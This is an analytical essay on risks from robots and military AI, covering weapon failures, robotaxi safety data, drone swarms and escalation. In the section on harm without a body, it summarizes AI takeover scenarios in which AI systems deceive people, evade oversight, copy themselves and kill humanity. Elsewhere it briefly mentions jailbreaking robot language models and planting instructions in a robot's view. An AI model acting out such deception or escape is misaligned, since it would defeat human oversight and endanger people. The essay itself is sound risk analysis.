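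The companies do address robots and weapons outside their main frameworks. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over contract terms for what a customer may use Claude for, and Google DeepMind's researchers have built separate safety tests for robots. But the main frameworks have served as a foundation for the laws in the EU, California and New York, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Legislators who start from the companies' lists of dangers may therefore leave out the same dangers.

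Critics consider this division of labour a serious mistake. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, complains that military AI, arguably the most dangerous use of AI, is missing from the AI safety debate. It cites Lavender and Gospel, programs that the Israeli military has used in Gaza to select targets in large numbers. Neither program is a robot, since each only produces targets for people and weapons to strike. If AI Now is right, the neglected category is therefore military AI in general, including software that controls no robot.

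*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate category of military systems that would receive extra scrutiny. To qualify, a system must depend on machine learning in a way that creates risks specific to AI, such as failure in unfamiliar surroundings. It must also contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises a human who makes the final choice. The category therefore includes software that recommends targets to a commander, but not Israel's older Harpy drone, because the drone follows simple, predictable rules. Seven of the paper's 26 example systems are command software.

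Their examples of failure explain why they ignore the machine's body. A weapon trained on images from many climates might pass its tests in temperate Europe but perform badly in the tropics. A weapon guarding a border might mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire, or advise soldiers to do so. In both cases the fault lies in what the software learned, and a targeting program on an office computer could make the same error. Their category therefore suits targeting mistakes better than a category of robots does, but it does not help with a ground robot that rolls over a wounded soldier, or with any corporate robot.

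### The same model in a chatbot and a robot

Critics of a separate category argue that foundation models in robots are merging the two kinds of risk. A model that invents a legal citation in a chat window could, in a drone, mistake a bus for a military vehicle. Boulanin describes several similar cases. If developers used a model to generate artificial training images, errors in those images would distort what the weapon recognizes. A weapon that takes spoken orders might misinterpret one and enter territory it was supposed to avoid. One meant to talk to people on the battlefield might fail to recognize a surrender in an accent it had rarely encountered. He concludes that such models mostly worsen familiar risks, such as unreliability and faster escalation, rather than create fundamentally new ones.

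The AI Now Institute, by contrast, sees no real separation between commercial models and those that armies deploy, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the gap between civilian and military AI unusually small.

In April 2025 Boulanin expected armies to adopt general-purpose AI slowly, starting with support functions such as maintenance and navigation. He argued that the models were too unreliable for weapons and that people with security clearances would have to label secret training data by hand. Since then Scout AI has demonstrated an attack by AI agents, and the Pentagon has been in a dispute with Anthropic over the right to use Claude in autonomous weapons. Demand seems to have grown faster than he expected, though neither event shows that a general-purpose model has chosen a target in combat.

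The best reply to the merger argument is that systems with the same flaw can pose different risks, because risk also depends on what surrounds the model. An engineer can put a simple controller between the model and the motors of a factory robot, so that the arm slows down whenever a person comes near, regardless of the model's commands. Engineers cannot build a comparable safeguard against a persuasive lie. Robots also face dangers that no test of a chatbot would reveal. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could arrange objects or writing in front of a robot so that its model takes a dangerous instruction from what it sees.

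The merger argument refutes the claim that the two kinds of risk have separate causes. If one model controls a hundred types of robot, inspectors who examine only the robots may find the same flaw a hundred times, perhaps only after a hundred accidents. Both the model and the robots need testing, and the need to test the robots is the only remaining argument for a separate category.

### Harm without a body

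An AI system could also do enormous damage without a robot. It might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that could let an AI system escape human control, none of which requires a body: acting independently towards goals, deceiving people, inferring what people think, recognizing its own situation, evading oversight, persuading people and copying itself. They judge that current systems can't yet combine such abilities well enough to pose this danger.

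Some writers on AI takeover have considered whether the AI would need robots. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without bodies, because a large enough population of them could make money, hack computers and recruit human allies to do physical work. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives robots a larger role. In its darker ending, AI systems wait until robots can run the economy without people, then kill most of humanity with biological weapons and use drones to kill the survivors. The robots matter chiefly as workers, since an AI that killed the people who run its power plants before robots could replace them would soon lose electricity.

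That scenario also provides the best reply to the objection. Human helpers can refuse, ask awkward questions or go to the police, so an AI system that depends on them is easier to stop. A large and capable robot workforce would remove this check. The number and abilities of robots could therefore affect how far a catastrophe went, even if it began entirely in software. An AI system might also take control of existing robots by hacking them, and Perlo and colleagues expect robots to become targets as AI makes cyberattacks more effective.

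These risks lie in the future. Today's humanoids place sheet metal in fixtures, and some can't get up after a fall, so they are not about to replace the people who run power plants. For now, the claim that robots are a greater danger than general-purpose AI is the weaker one, at least for the worst cases. But a separate category doesn't depend on that claim, since governments regulate cars and medicines separately without first deciding which is more dangerous.

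### Do a drone and a warehouse cart belong together?

The table supports the objection that seems hardest to answer, which is that in some respects a warehouse cart has more in common with a chatbot than with an attack drone. Its makers do not mean it to hurt anyone, they sell it to ordinary businesses, and they can usually fix it after a complaint. Rules that make sense for one kind of robot can be absurd for the other. EU law covers emergency stops on industrial machines, for example, but no army will give the people it targets a way to stop a missile. Even experts who bring robots into the AI debate tend to keep the two kinds apart. Perlo and colleagues say little about military robots, and the World Internet Conference leaves them out.

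One argument for a joint category is that military and corporate robots share parts, suppliers and weaknesses. Mud on a lens, a lost network connection or a slippery surface can cause either a delivery robot or an armed ground vehicle to fail. Foundation intends the same humanoid, Phantom, for factories and battlefields. Buyers can also turn civilian machines into weapons, as Ukrainian and Russian soldiers have done with hobby drones. Perlo and colleagues add that the immediate danger of malicious attacks comes from robots already on sale, such as four-legged robots whose language models a stranger can jailbreak. If a factory discovers a dangerous fault in a humanoid's knee, an army with the same humanoid needs to know about it.

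These are good reasons to share tests and accident reports, but they don't show that one law should cover both. Aviation law has had a similar split for decades. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil flight, does not apply to military aircraft, although the same companies often build both kinds and both can develop wing cracks from metal fatigue.

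## How do these robots fail, and how often?

Outsiders can estimate how often corporate robots hurt people, because American employers must report deaths at work and robotaxi companies must report crashes. Armies publish almost nothing comparable. The AI Now Institute complains that only the providers know how Israel's Lavender and Gospel programs performed in evaluations. The best-documented military failures happened in 2003, when two shots by American Patriot missile batteries killed three allied airmen.

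### Where the loop breaks

Software that has learned from examples works best in conditions that resemble those examples. A model trained to recognize military vehicles from pictures taken in forests, for instance, may rely on finding a dark, angular shape against green, which wouldn't work in a desert. Engineers call such software brittle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who give this hypothetical example, add that performance can drop quickly after changes a person would consider irrelevant. Unless engineers have built in a check for unfamiliar input, the program still gives every object a label and a confidence score, so the operator sees no sign of a problem.

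Training in simulation causes a related problem. A simulated robot can fall a million times without breaking, but its floor has only the friction and clutter that developers included. Perlo and colleagues note that researchers still struggle to make models trained this way behave as intended in the real world.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how a rule that usually works can cause harm in an unusual situation. A human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. That response is right after most minor crashes, but the pedestrian was under the car, which dragged her about six metres.

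Sensors can also feed bad data to software that is otherwise sound. Mud, fog or low sun may hide a person from a camera, though a robot that detects the loss can slow down. False data that look normal are more dangerous. For example, an enemy can transmit false satellite positioning signals so that a drone miscalculates its location without any sign of trouble. Stray interference can also produce false data without an enemy, by making a radar display an object that does not exist.

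When a robot loses its radio link, it stops receiving information as well as orders. Its operators may know that a ceasefire has begun, or that friendly troops have moved into the target area, but have no way to pass this on. Even a robot that stops when it loses its link can be dangerous, for example if a robotaxi stops in a junction and blocks an ambulance.

Sometimes a robot follows an instruction correctly and still does the wrong thing. A worker who tells a robot to "clear the aisle" probably does not want it to push a colleague out of the way. Older machines do not interpret language, but the same command can have different effects in different modes, and an operator under pressure may forget which mode the machine is in.

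### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control cabin and several missile launchers. An operator must authorize each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them.

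According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a long chain of failures led to the shot. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the battery's electronic query and identified the aircraft as friendly, but it had a fault, probably a loss of power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the aircrew. The battery couldn't try the second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators lacked wider information about air traffic. The Patriot's software recognized anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover the many types that exist worldwide, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met those criteria.

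The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft, because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. That training encouraged what psychologists call *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

After this accident, commanders put the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before any shot, but left the software in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution led to the next accident. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the software was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. Its missile's seeker found a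 US Navy F/A-18 instead of the nonexistent target, and the pilot died.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, was not surprised, because he had written a paper on the dangers of automating air defence in 1992 and Army tests had since shown that the Patriot's software misclassified aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) found that this information did not reach the operators' training. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case, which Hawley considers unfair because the crews did what the Army had taught them.

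The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot system. Hawley doubts that this can work reliably, since people are bad at watching a screen for hours and then making the right decision in a minute. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Whether more operator control helps may depend on the threat. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and destroyed at least eight. Such engagements are too fast and complex for a person to direct each step. But a second check by the operator would have helped when the target was an aircraft descending towards a friendly base.

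People also shoot down friendly aircraft when no automated weapon is involved. In March 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait, though everyone aboard survived. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait* (2026) reported that most suspicion fell on a Kuwaiti Patriot battery. But an American official told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired three missiles at them, according to Digi24's *Cum au fost doborâte cele trei avioane americane F-15, considerate invincibile*. If the official was right, the incident is evidence of how human judgment can fail in a crowded sky, and a fair assessment of an automated weapon has to compare its errors with human mistakes like this one.

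### Why rare targets cause false alarms

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags if real targets are rare. Suppose an army scans 100,000 people, of whom 100 are lawful targets, with a classifier that finds 99 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 99 targets and 999 other people, so only about 9 percent of its flags are correct. A commander who has heard that the system is "99 percent accurate" would probably expect the vast majority to be correct.

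If a person reviewed every flag, removed 90 percent of the wrong ones and kept all the correct ones, about 100 wrong flags would remain alongside the 99 correct ones. About half of the people still on the list would not be lawful targets. Few real reviewers would do so well. A reviewer with a strong automation bias who caught only 10 percent of the errors would leave about 899 wrong flags, raising the share of correct ones only from 9 to 10 percent.

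So few flags are correct mainly because lawful targets are rare. If 10,000 of the 100,000 people were lawful targets, the same classifier would produce 9,900 correct flags and 900 wrong ones, so 92 percent would be correct without any review. A system that performs well at the front, where most people in view are soldiers, may therefore perform very poorly in a city. For 90 percent of its flags to be correct in the original case, the classifier could wrongly flag only 11 people instead of 999.

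The Patriot's record in 2003 has the same pattern. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But the American batteries carried out only eleven engagements in the campaign, so these two mistakes made up 18 percent of them. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1 and warned that, with possibly millions of radar observations of friendly aircraft, even very unlikely errors could kill someone. It also found that the system's largely automatic procedure was designed for heavy missile attacks, in which most of what the radar detects is hostile.

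### Deaths and injuries at work

Industrial robots rarely kill anyone, and the deaths usually have little to do with misclassification. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a federal register of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", checked each match by hand, and confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years. Work injuries of all kinds kill more than 5,000 Americans in a typical year.

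In 32 of the 41 cases, the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power. Twenty-four deaths happened during maintenance, often while somebody was clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. In one case that federal investigators examined, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. Layne concludes that the most effective protection from traditional industrial robots is to keep people out of the enclosure and to cut and lock off a robot's power before anyone works on it.

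The count may be too low, since it depends on the words that officials used in short descriptions. It also isn't a rate, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent near robots. Still, the risk per robot has probably fallen, since deaths rose only from 19 to 22 between the first half of the period and the second, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000.

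Injuries are much more common. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims in that one state, 85 percent of which required only medical care or at most a week away from work. Annual claims fell by 51 percent over the period, and the more serious ones by 61 percent. American workplaces in general became safer in those years, so better robots don't explain the whole decline. About a fifth of the claims were for strains and similar injuries, some of which came from lifting robot parts, so the total includes injuries that robots didn't cause.

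About three quarters of the Ohio claims involved robotic arms that share a workspace with people, where fences are less useful as a safeguard. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injuries in federal records, calls for sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, and for measures to prevent finger amputations after contact.

Perlo and colleagues, by contrast, cite several reports that industrial injuries increased after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. The findings may differ partly because studies measured injuries at different times. Suresh and colleagues cite research from developing countries in which injury rates rose in the first years after robots arrived, then fell as safety rules took effect. Robots that take over heavy work can also prevent harm that doesn't appear in accident records. A German study cited by Suresh and colleagues linked robots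 to a 5 percent fall in disability.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

The best evidence that robots can do a dangerous job more safely than people comes from Waymo's robotaxis. In a peer-reviewed paper, Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team at Waymo, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, regardless of who was at fault. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85 percent reduction in suspected serious injuries.

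The company has since published more data, and the result has changed little. Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles through March 2026. By the end of June, the total was about 271 million miles and the reduction was 95 percent, or 55 crashes, according to Waymo's online tables. That implies about three such crashes where average human drivers would have had 58.

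Insurance claims provide a useful check because people other than Waymo file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 25.3 million miles, which found that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. The reductions were almost as large, at 86 and 90 percent, when compared with people driving recent models with advanced driver assistance, which suggests that the difference is not merely due to Waymo's newer cars and modern safety equipment.

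These results do not cover all driving. Analysts point out that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison. The United States has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, and at that rate about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's whole distance.

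Good results from one company don't establish that a competitor's cars are safe. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company that files federal crash reports, but it compares only the mix of crash types, not how often crashes happen. Its findings fit Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

### One fault, a thousand robots

A low average accident rate can conceal the risk of a common-mode failure, in which many robots fail at once from the same cause. In another example with invented numbers, two companies each operate 1,000 robots, and each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. In the first fleet, robots fail independently from faults such as a worn bearing or a cracked lens. In the second, the hardware never fails, but a shared software fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of stopping every robot.

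| Invented fleet of 1,000 robots | Independent faults | One shared software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any failure | About 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a whole year without a failure | Practically zero | About 69% |
| Likely worst day in ten years | 6 or 7 failures | 1,000 failures |

Both fleets average one robot failure a day. In the first, each of the 1,000 robots has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. In the second, a shared fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of stopping all 1,000 at once. Over ten years, the second company has a 97 percent chance of losing its whole fleet on at least one day, while the first would do so only if 1,000 independent failures happened on the same day. A few mechanics could keep the first fleet running, but they couldn't keep the second running on a day when every robot failed.

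The second fleet will also look safer during any short trial. After a year it will probably have had no breakdowns, while the first company's fleet will have had about 365. An inspector who relied on that record would approve the wrong fleet if simultaneous failures are much worse than the same number spread over years, as they usually would be for weapons. A thousand drones that misidentify the same kind of vehicle on one morning could kill a column of refugees, or trigger return fire from an enemy's automated defences.

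Real fleets fall between these extremes. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled 950 cars because they all had the same software as the car that had dragged the pedestrian. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall over a fault that could let its cars drive past stopped school buses. The cars didn't all fail at once in either case, because the fault appeared only when a car met a particular situation.

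An outside event can put many cars into that situation at once. Later in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. A remote worker could have resolved a single request in seconds, but so many arrived at once that responses were delayed. Cars stood still in the streets, and Waymo suspended its service.

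### Robots that run on language models

Researchers have tested language models as robot controllers mostly by questioning them, which is safer than running them on real robots but doesn't show how a real robot would behave. Andrew Hundt and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked several models to make decisions that a robot might face around people. Some models labelled people described as "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as able-bodied. When given free-form commands, models also accepted instructions that no robot should follow, such as taking away a person's mobility aid.

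A human carer who took somebody's wheelchair on request would know without a rule that something was wrong. The models' training data presumably included plenty about wheelchairs, but the tests show that this does not reliably block a harmful command. People can also manipulate robots run by language models into unsafe acts. Hundt and colleagues first released their results in 2024, so the models they tested are several generations old, and the failure rates may not apply to current models.

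Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model can recognize dangerous or undesirable situations. Sermanet and colleagues (2025) generated the questions from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes. They also tried giving models a "constitution", a written list of rules for robot behaviour. Agreement with the desired answers was highest, at 84.3 percent, with a constitution that a model had helped generate, compared with human-written rules or no rules. Google DeepMind later released a second version with video and new kinds of question.

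The benchmark concentrates on awkward situations that may seldom arise, so an 84 percent score does not mean that a robot would do something dangerous in 16 percent of its working day. But a household robot makes thousands of decisions a week, and even rare misjudgments would add up across a large fleet. A model can also answer correctly that boiling water burns people and still cause an accident if the robot misjudges the distance to the table. Measuring that risk requires many hours of operation around people. Waymo has logged such hours on the road, but today's humanoids have logged few.

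## Could autonomous weapons start wars or kill on a mass scale?

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft, so nobody retaliated. If a battery on a tense border mistakenly shot down a rival's plane, the rival might shoot back, perhaps with automated weapons of its own. Writers on catastrophic risk fear this kind of escalation. They also fear that governments will go to war more readily if machines do the fighting, that cheap drones will let a few people kill many, and that such weapons will spread to small states and armed groups.

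### People, vehicles and other machines

How much harm an autonomous weapon could do depends partly on what it attacks. In a 2020 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Anthony Aguirre distinguishes between weapons that target people, crewed vehicles and installations, and other autonomous weapons. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against some of these weapons.

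The argument about mass killing applies mainly to weapons aimed at people, because every inhabitant of a city is a possible target and a few grams of explosive are enough to kill each one. Drones that attack only tanks run out of targets once the tanks are destroyed, and a tank is very probably a lawful target.

Some autonomous weapons attack other machines, such as the automatic guns that warships fire at incoming missiles. Hardly anyone wants to ban these guns, but weapons that attack machines can still be dangerous. A very good missile shield might convince a government that it could survive a nuclear war, and two drone fleets built to fight each other could begin a battle that neither government ordered.

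Aguirre acknowledges that armies might quickly switch small drones from one kind of target to another. Pilots in Ukraine already fly similar quadcopters into both trucks and soldiers. A ban on weapons aimed at people would therefore have to cover both the drone's design and what its software is set to look for.

### Reacting faster than people can intervene

Suppose two rival navies send drones to patrol the same strait. Each navy programs its drones to return fire immediately, since a drone that waits for an officer's approval may be destroyed first. One drone mistakes a sharp turn for an attack and fires. The others return fire within seconds, as programmed. By the time the officers work out what is happening, each government has evidence that the other attacked.

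*Algorithmic Stability*, a CSIS study of AI and deterrence, notes that other analysts warn of such "flash wars". The name recalls the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 percent before they regained most of the loss within the hour. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, considers similar "circuit breakers" vital for autonomous weapons, according to a summary by Rodriguez, who interviewed him. But nobody has the authority to stop two hostile navies at once, as an exchange can stop all its traders.

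Better software might not solve the problem. Commanders want to know in advance what their weapons will do, but as Aguirre points out, an enemy who can predict a weapon's behaviour can exploit it. Designers therefore have a reason to make their weapons less predictable. They also have a reason to make them faster, because a side that builds in a pause for reflection gives the other an advantage.

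RAND, an American policy research organization, explored this danger in a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to hold back a China that dominated the region, and all four countries had AI and autonomous systems. Players put their machines on different autonomy settings to signal resolve. The machines' speed then led to unintended escalation. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might just destroy one another and nobody would care. She said the fighting instead escalated until people died, which "really raised the temperature".

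RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. One plausible reason is that sinking a crewed ship kills people and is likely to provoke an angry response. However, allies and enemies may not see a switch to uncrewed ships as a sign of weaker commitment.

RAND called the study exploratory and recommended wargaming more scenarios. One game can show how escalation might happen but not how likely it is. Nobody had fielded forces like these, so the organizers had to make assumptions about how the machines would behave. The result depends largely on the assumption that they react very fast.

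A later war game, organized by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, put large uncrewed forces into a crisis over Philippine waters around 2030. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander who helped organize the game, found that current rules for avoiding collisions fit uncrewed vessels poorly. Some require a lookout on duty at all times, which a ship without a crew can't provide.

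Sceptics reply that a skirmish becomes a war only if governments decide to continue it. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, four RAND researchers argue that accidents are unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear weapons discourage aggression.

Real incidents support this view. A Chinese fighter pilot died in 2001 when his jet collided with an American spy plane, and China held the American crew for more than a week, but neither country attacked the other. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. His decision suggests that governments can tolerate losing machines more easily than losing people.

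In both cases, though, leaders had hours or days to think. A battle between drones might be over in minutes, and if it sank a crewed ship, hundreds of sailors would be dead before leaders began to deliberate. The sceptics' reply is therefore more convincing about a world war than about the first deadly clash. It also depends on leaders getting sound advice. League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a wargame in which AI players took part in a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, and concludes that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from.

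### When a country's own soldiers are not at risk

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue that having to justify soldiers' deaths to the public restrains leaders from going to war, and that autonomous weapons would weaken this restraint. A strong country could invade a weak one with less opposition at home. Two strong countries could also start small clashes more easily, and any of these might grow into a larger war.

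Even if autonomous weapons obeyed basic military ethics and killed no more civilians than soldiers would, total deaths could rise. If each war killed 40 percent fewer people but governments fought twice as many wars, 20 percent more people would die. On this argument, better weapons make the problem worse, because the more soldiers they can replace, the easier it is for the side that owns them to go to war.

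The weaker side might also turn to terrorism or assassination in the invader's own cities if the invading force has hardly any soldiers to kill. With fewer reporters and soldiers there to describe what happened, war crimes would also be easier to hide. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore want armies to keep a substantial human presence wherever they use autonomous weapons. This would deliberately leave some soldiers in danger, and few generals or parents of soldiers are likely to welcome it.

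There is little direct evidence. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation from 2023, uses a game-theoretic model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering the economic costs and increasing the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain. The dissertation also found that robotic technology made no significant difference to Russian public support for a military intervention, and that moral arguments had the greatest influence.

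The Russian result counts against the idea that people become more supportive of war as soon as robots can fight it. But it comes from one proposed scenario in one country, and a government that faces free elections may worry more about casualties.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that states go to war mainly over national interests, not because their weapons have become more precise. Russia's invasion of Ukraine supports this objection, since enormous losses did not make Moscow stop. The argument that autonomous weapons make it politically easier to use force is more persuasive for small attacks. The United States has used drones for years to kill people in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, where a large ground invasion was never likely. Autonomous weapons could let more governments do this, which would be a serious change even if the number of full-scale wars stayed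 the same.

### Swarms that kill people

In 2017, the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones recognize faces and kill people with small explosive charges. Aguirre argues that such drones would be weapons of mass destruction, which he defines as weapons that let one person kill many without an army's support. Rifles don't meet this definition, because killing a thousand times as many people with them takes roughly a thousand times as many soldiers.

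Aguirre estimates that each drone could cost 100 dollars in mass production. If delivery doubles that cost and half the drones succeed, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and 40 million dollars, or 400 dollars per death. He thinks the drones could plausibly fit into a 40-foot shipping container, which has room for about a third of a litre per drone, roughly the volume of a drinks can.

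The forum commenter's objections are mostly about what happens after somebody opens the container. The smallest drones had a range of about 100 metres in 2020, and those that could fly several kilometres cost several hundred dollars or more. At 20 kilometres an hour, a drone would need half an hour to reach targets 10 kilometres away. The first explosions would warn everyone else, and most people in a city are usually indoors or in vehicles. Using several containers would shorten the flights but make the attack harder to coordinate. The commenter also doubts that terrorists could order hundreds of thousands of killing machines without anyone noticing.

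In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke ask whether swarms could cause a global catastrophe. They set the threshold at one million deaths across several regions, over a period of minutes to several years. They conclude that swarms could cause mass casualties in cities but are unlikely to reach this threshold in the near future.

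Aguirre's drone swarm would cost $40 million, while one estimate puts an American Minuteman III missile with its three nuclear warheads at $48.5 million, so a nuclear-armed state would gain little by switching to drones. A state without nuclear weapons might still be interested, because drones require no uranium or plutonium.

Maas and colleagues also doubted that factories could make enough drones. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. But in 2024 Ukraine alone bought nearly two million drones for its war with Russia. At its highest reported rate, it launches more drones in ten days than the world's armed forces were forecast to buy in ten years. If half of two million drones each killed one person, the deaths would reach the threshold of one million.

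Ukraine's drones have killed far fewer people than that. Many miss, lose their signal or attack vehicles, and soldiers at the front disperse, dig in and use jammers. Civilians in an unprepared city would be easier targets, but an attacker would first have to get the drones there. For Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine's security service hid drones in trucks and launched them close to Russian airfields. Ukraine says it used 117 drones and spent more than eighteen months preparing. The operation shows that a state can secretly bring small drones within range of a distant target, but Aguirre's attack would require about 1,700 times as many.

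Production is therefore a weaker obstacle than it seemed, but delivery is still a strong one. Armies also have reasons to build larger swarms. In 2020 the US Navy was already discussing attacks by up to a million drones, and *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the American military look for uses of AI that exploit large numbers.

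Maas and colleagues leave several possibilities open. Drones could spread chemical or biological agents, and the death toll would then depend on the agent. They could attack nuclear power plants or narrow shipping canals, although an attacker wouldn't need autonomous drones for that. A government could also use swarms to repress or exterminate part of its own population without having to cross a border or overcome foreign air defences.

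### Spread to small states and armed groups

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make, but drones have no comparable bottleneck. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition (circling attack drones such as the Switchblade 600) in 16 countries. Much of the software for recognizing objects and avoiding obstacles is free to download because researchers developed it for cars and warehouses.

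The chips are ordinary too. The American firm Shield AI has listed computing needs for its V-Bat drone that match a small Nvidia module, which performs 100 trillion operations a second. American export controls use a score that multiplies trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. The module scores at most 800, well below the threshold of 4,800. Simmons-Edler and colleagues overstate the gap, putting the module at less than one forty-eighth of the threshold, because they leave out the number of bits. Russia's Lancet drone has used an older module from the same product line.

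Small and medium-sized states have reason to want autonomous weapons, since they can't match a great power's air force plane for plane. Armed groups have already used drones to attack oil pipelines and airports in the war in Yemen. Aguirre expects autonomy to lead to more assassinations, because an attacker would need less skill, run less risk of capture and not have to watch the victim die.

But armed groups can already do much of this with piloted drones. Autonomy would help them mainly where jamming cuts the radio link or where they have too few pilots. Training a reliable targeting system also takes military images, which are harder to get than code. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the quality of such data to be the main limit on how well these weapons work and how far they spread. An armed group that doesn't care whom it hits could manage with much worse data. Such groups are therefore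 most likely to get crude weapons, which could terrorize a city but probably not kill 100,000 people.

#### The effect on AI research

Governments that want to stop the spread of autonomous weapons may try to restrict AI research itself. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that governments will censor publications, refuse visas and limit contact between scientists, as they did with nuclear physics. The United States has already barred some Chinese researchers and blacklisted several Chinese universities for work on AI weapons. Universities elsewhere might also come under pressure to work for the armed forces, and public money might shift towards research with military uses.

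Their historical warning is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled in the 1950s and who then became the father of China's rocket programme. They argue that general restrictions would come too late, since the knowledge is already public, and would mainly hurt civilian science. They say governments should instead guard finished targeting models and military training data. This is sensible for weapons that run on small, specialized models, but less so for robots that run on large foundation models. Those models need far more computing power to train, so export controls on advanced chips could slow the robots' development.

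### Strategic risks and the "killer robot"

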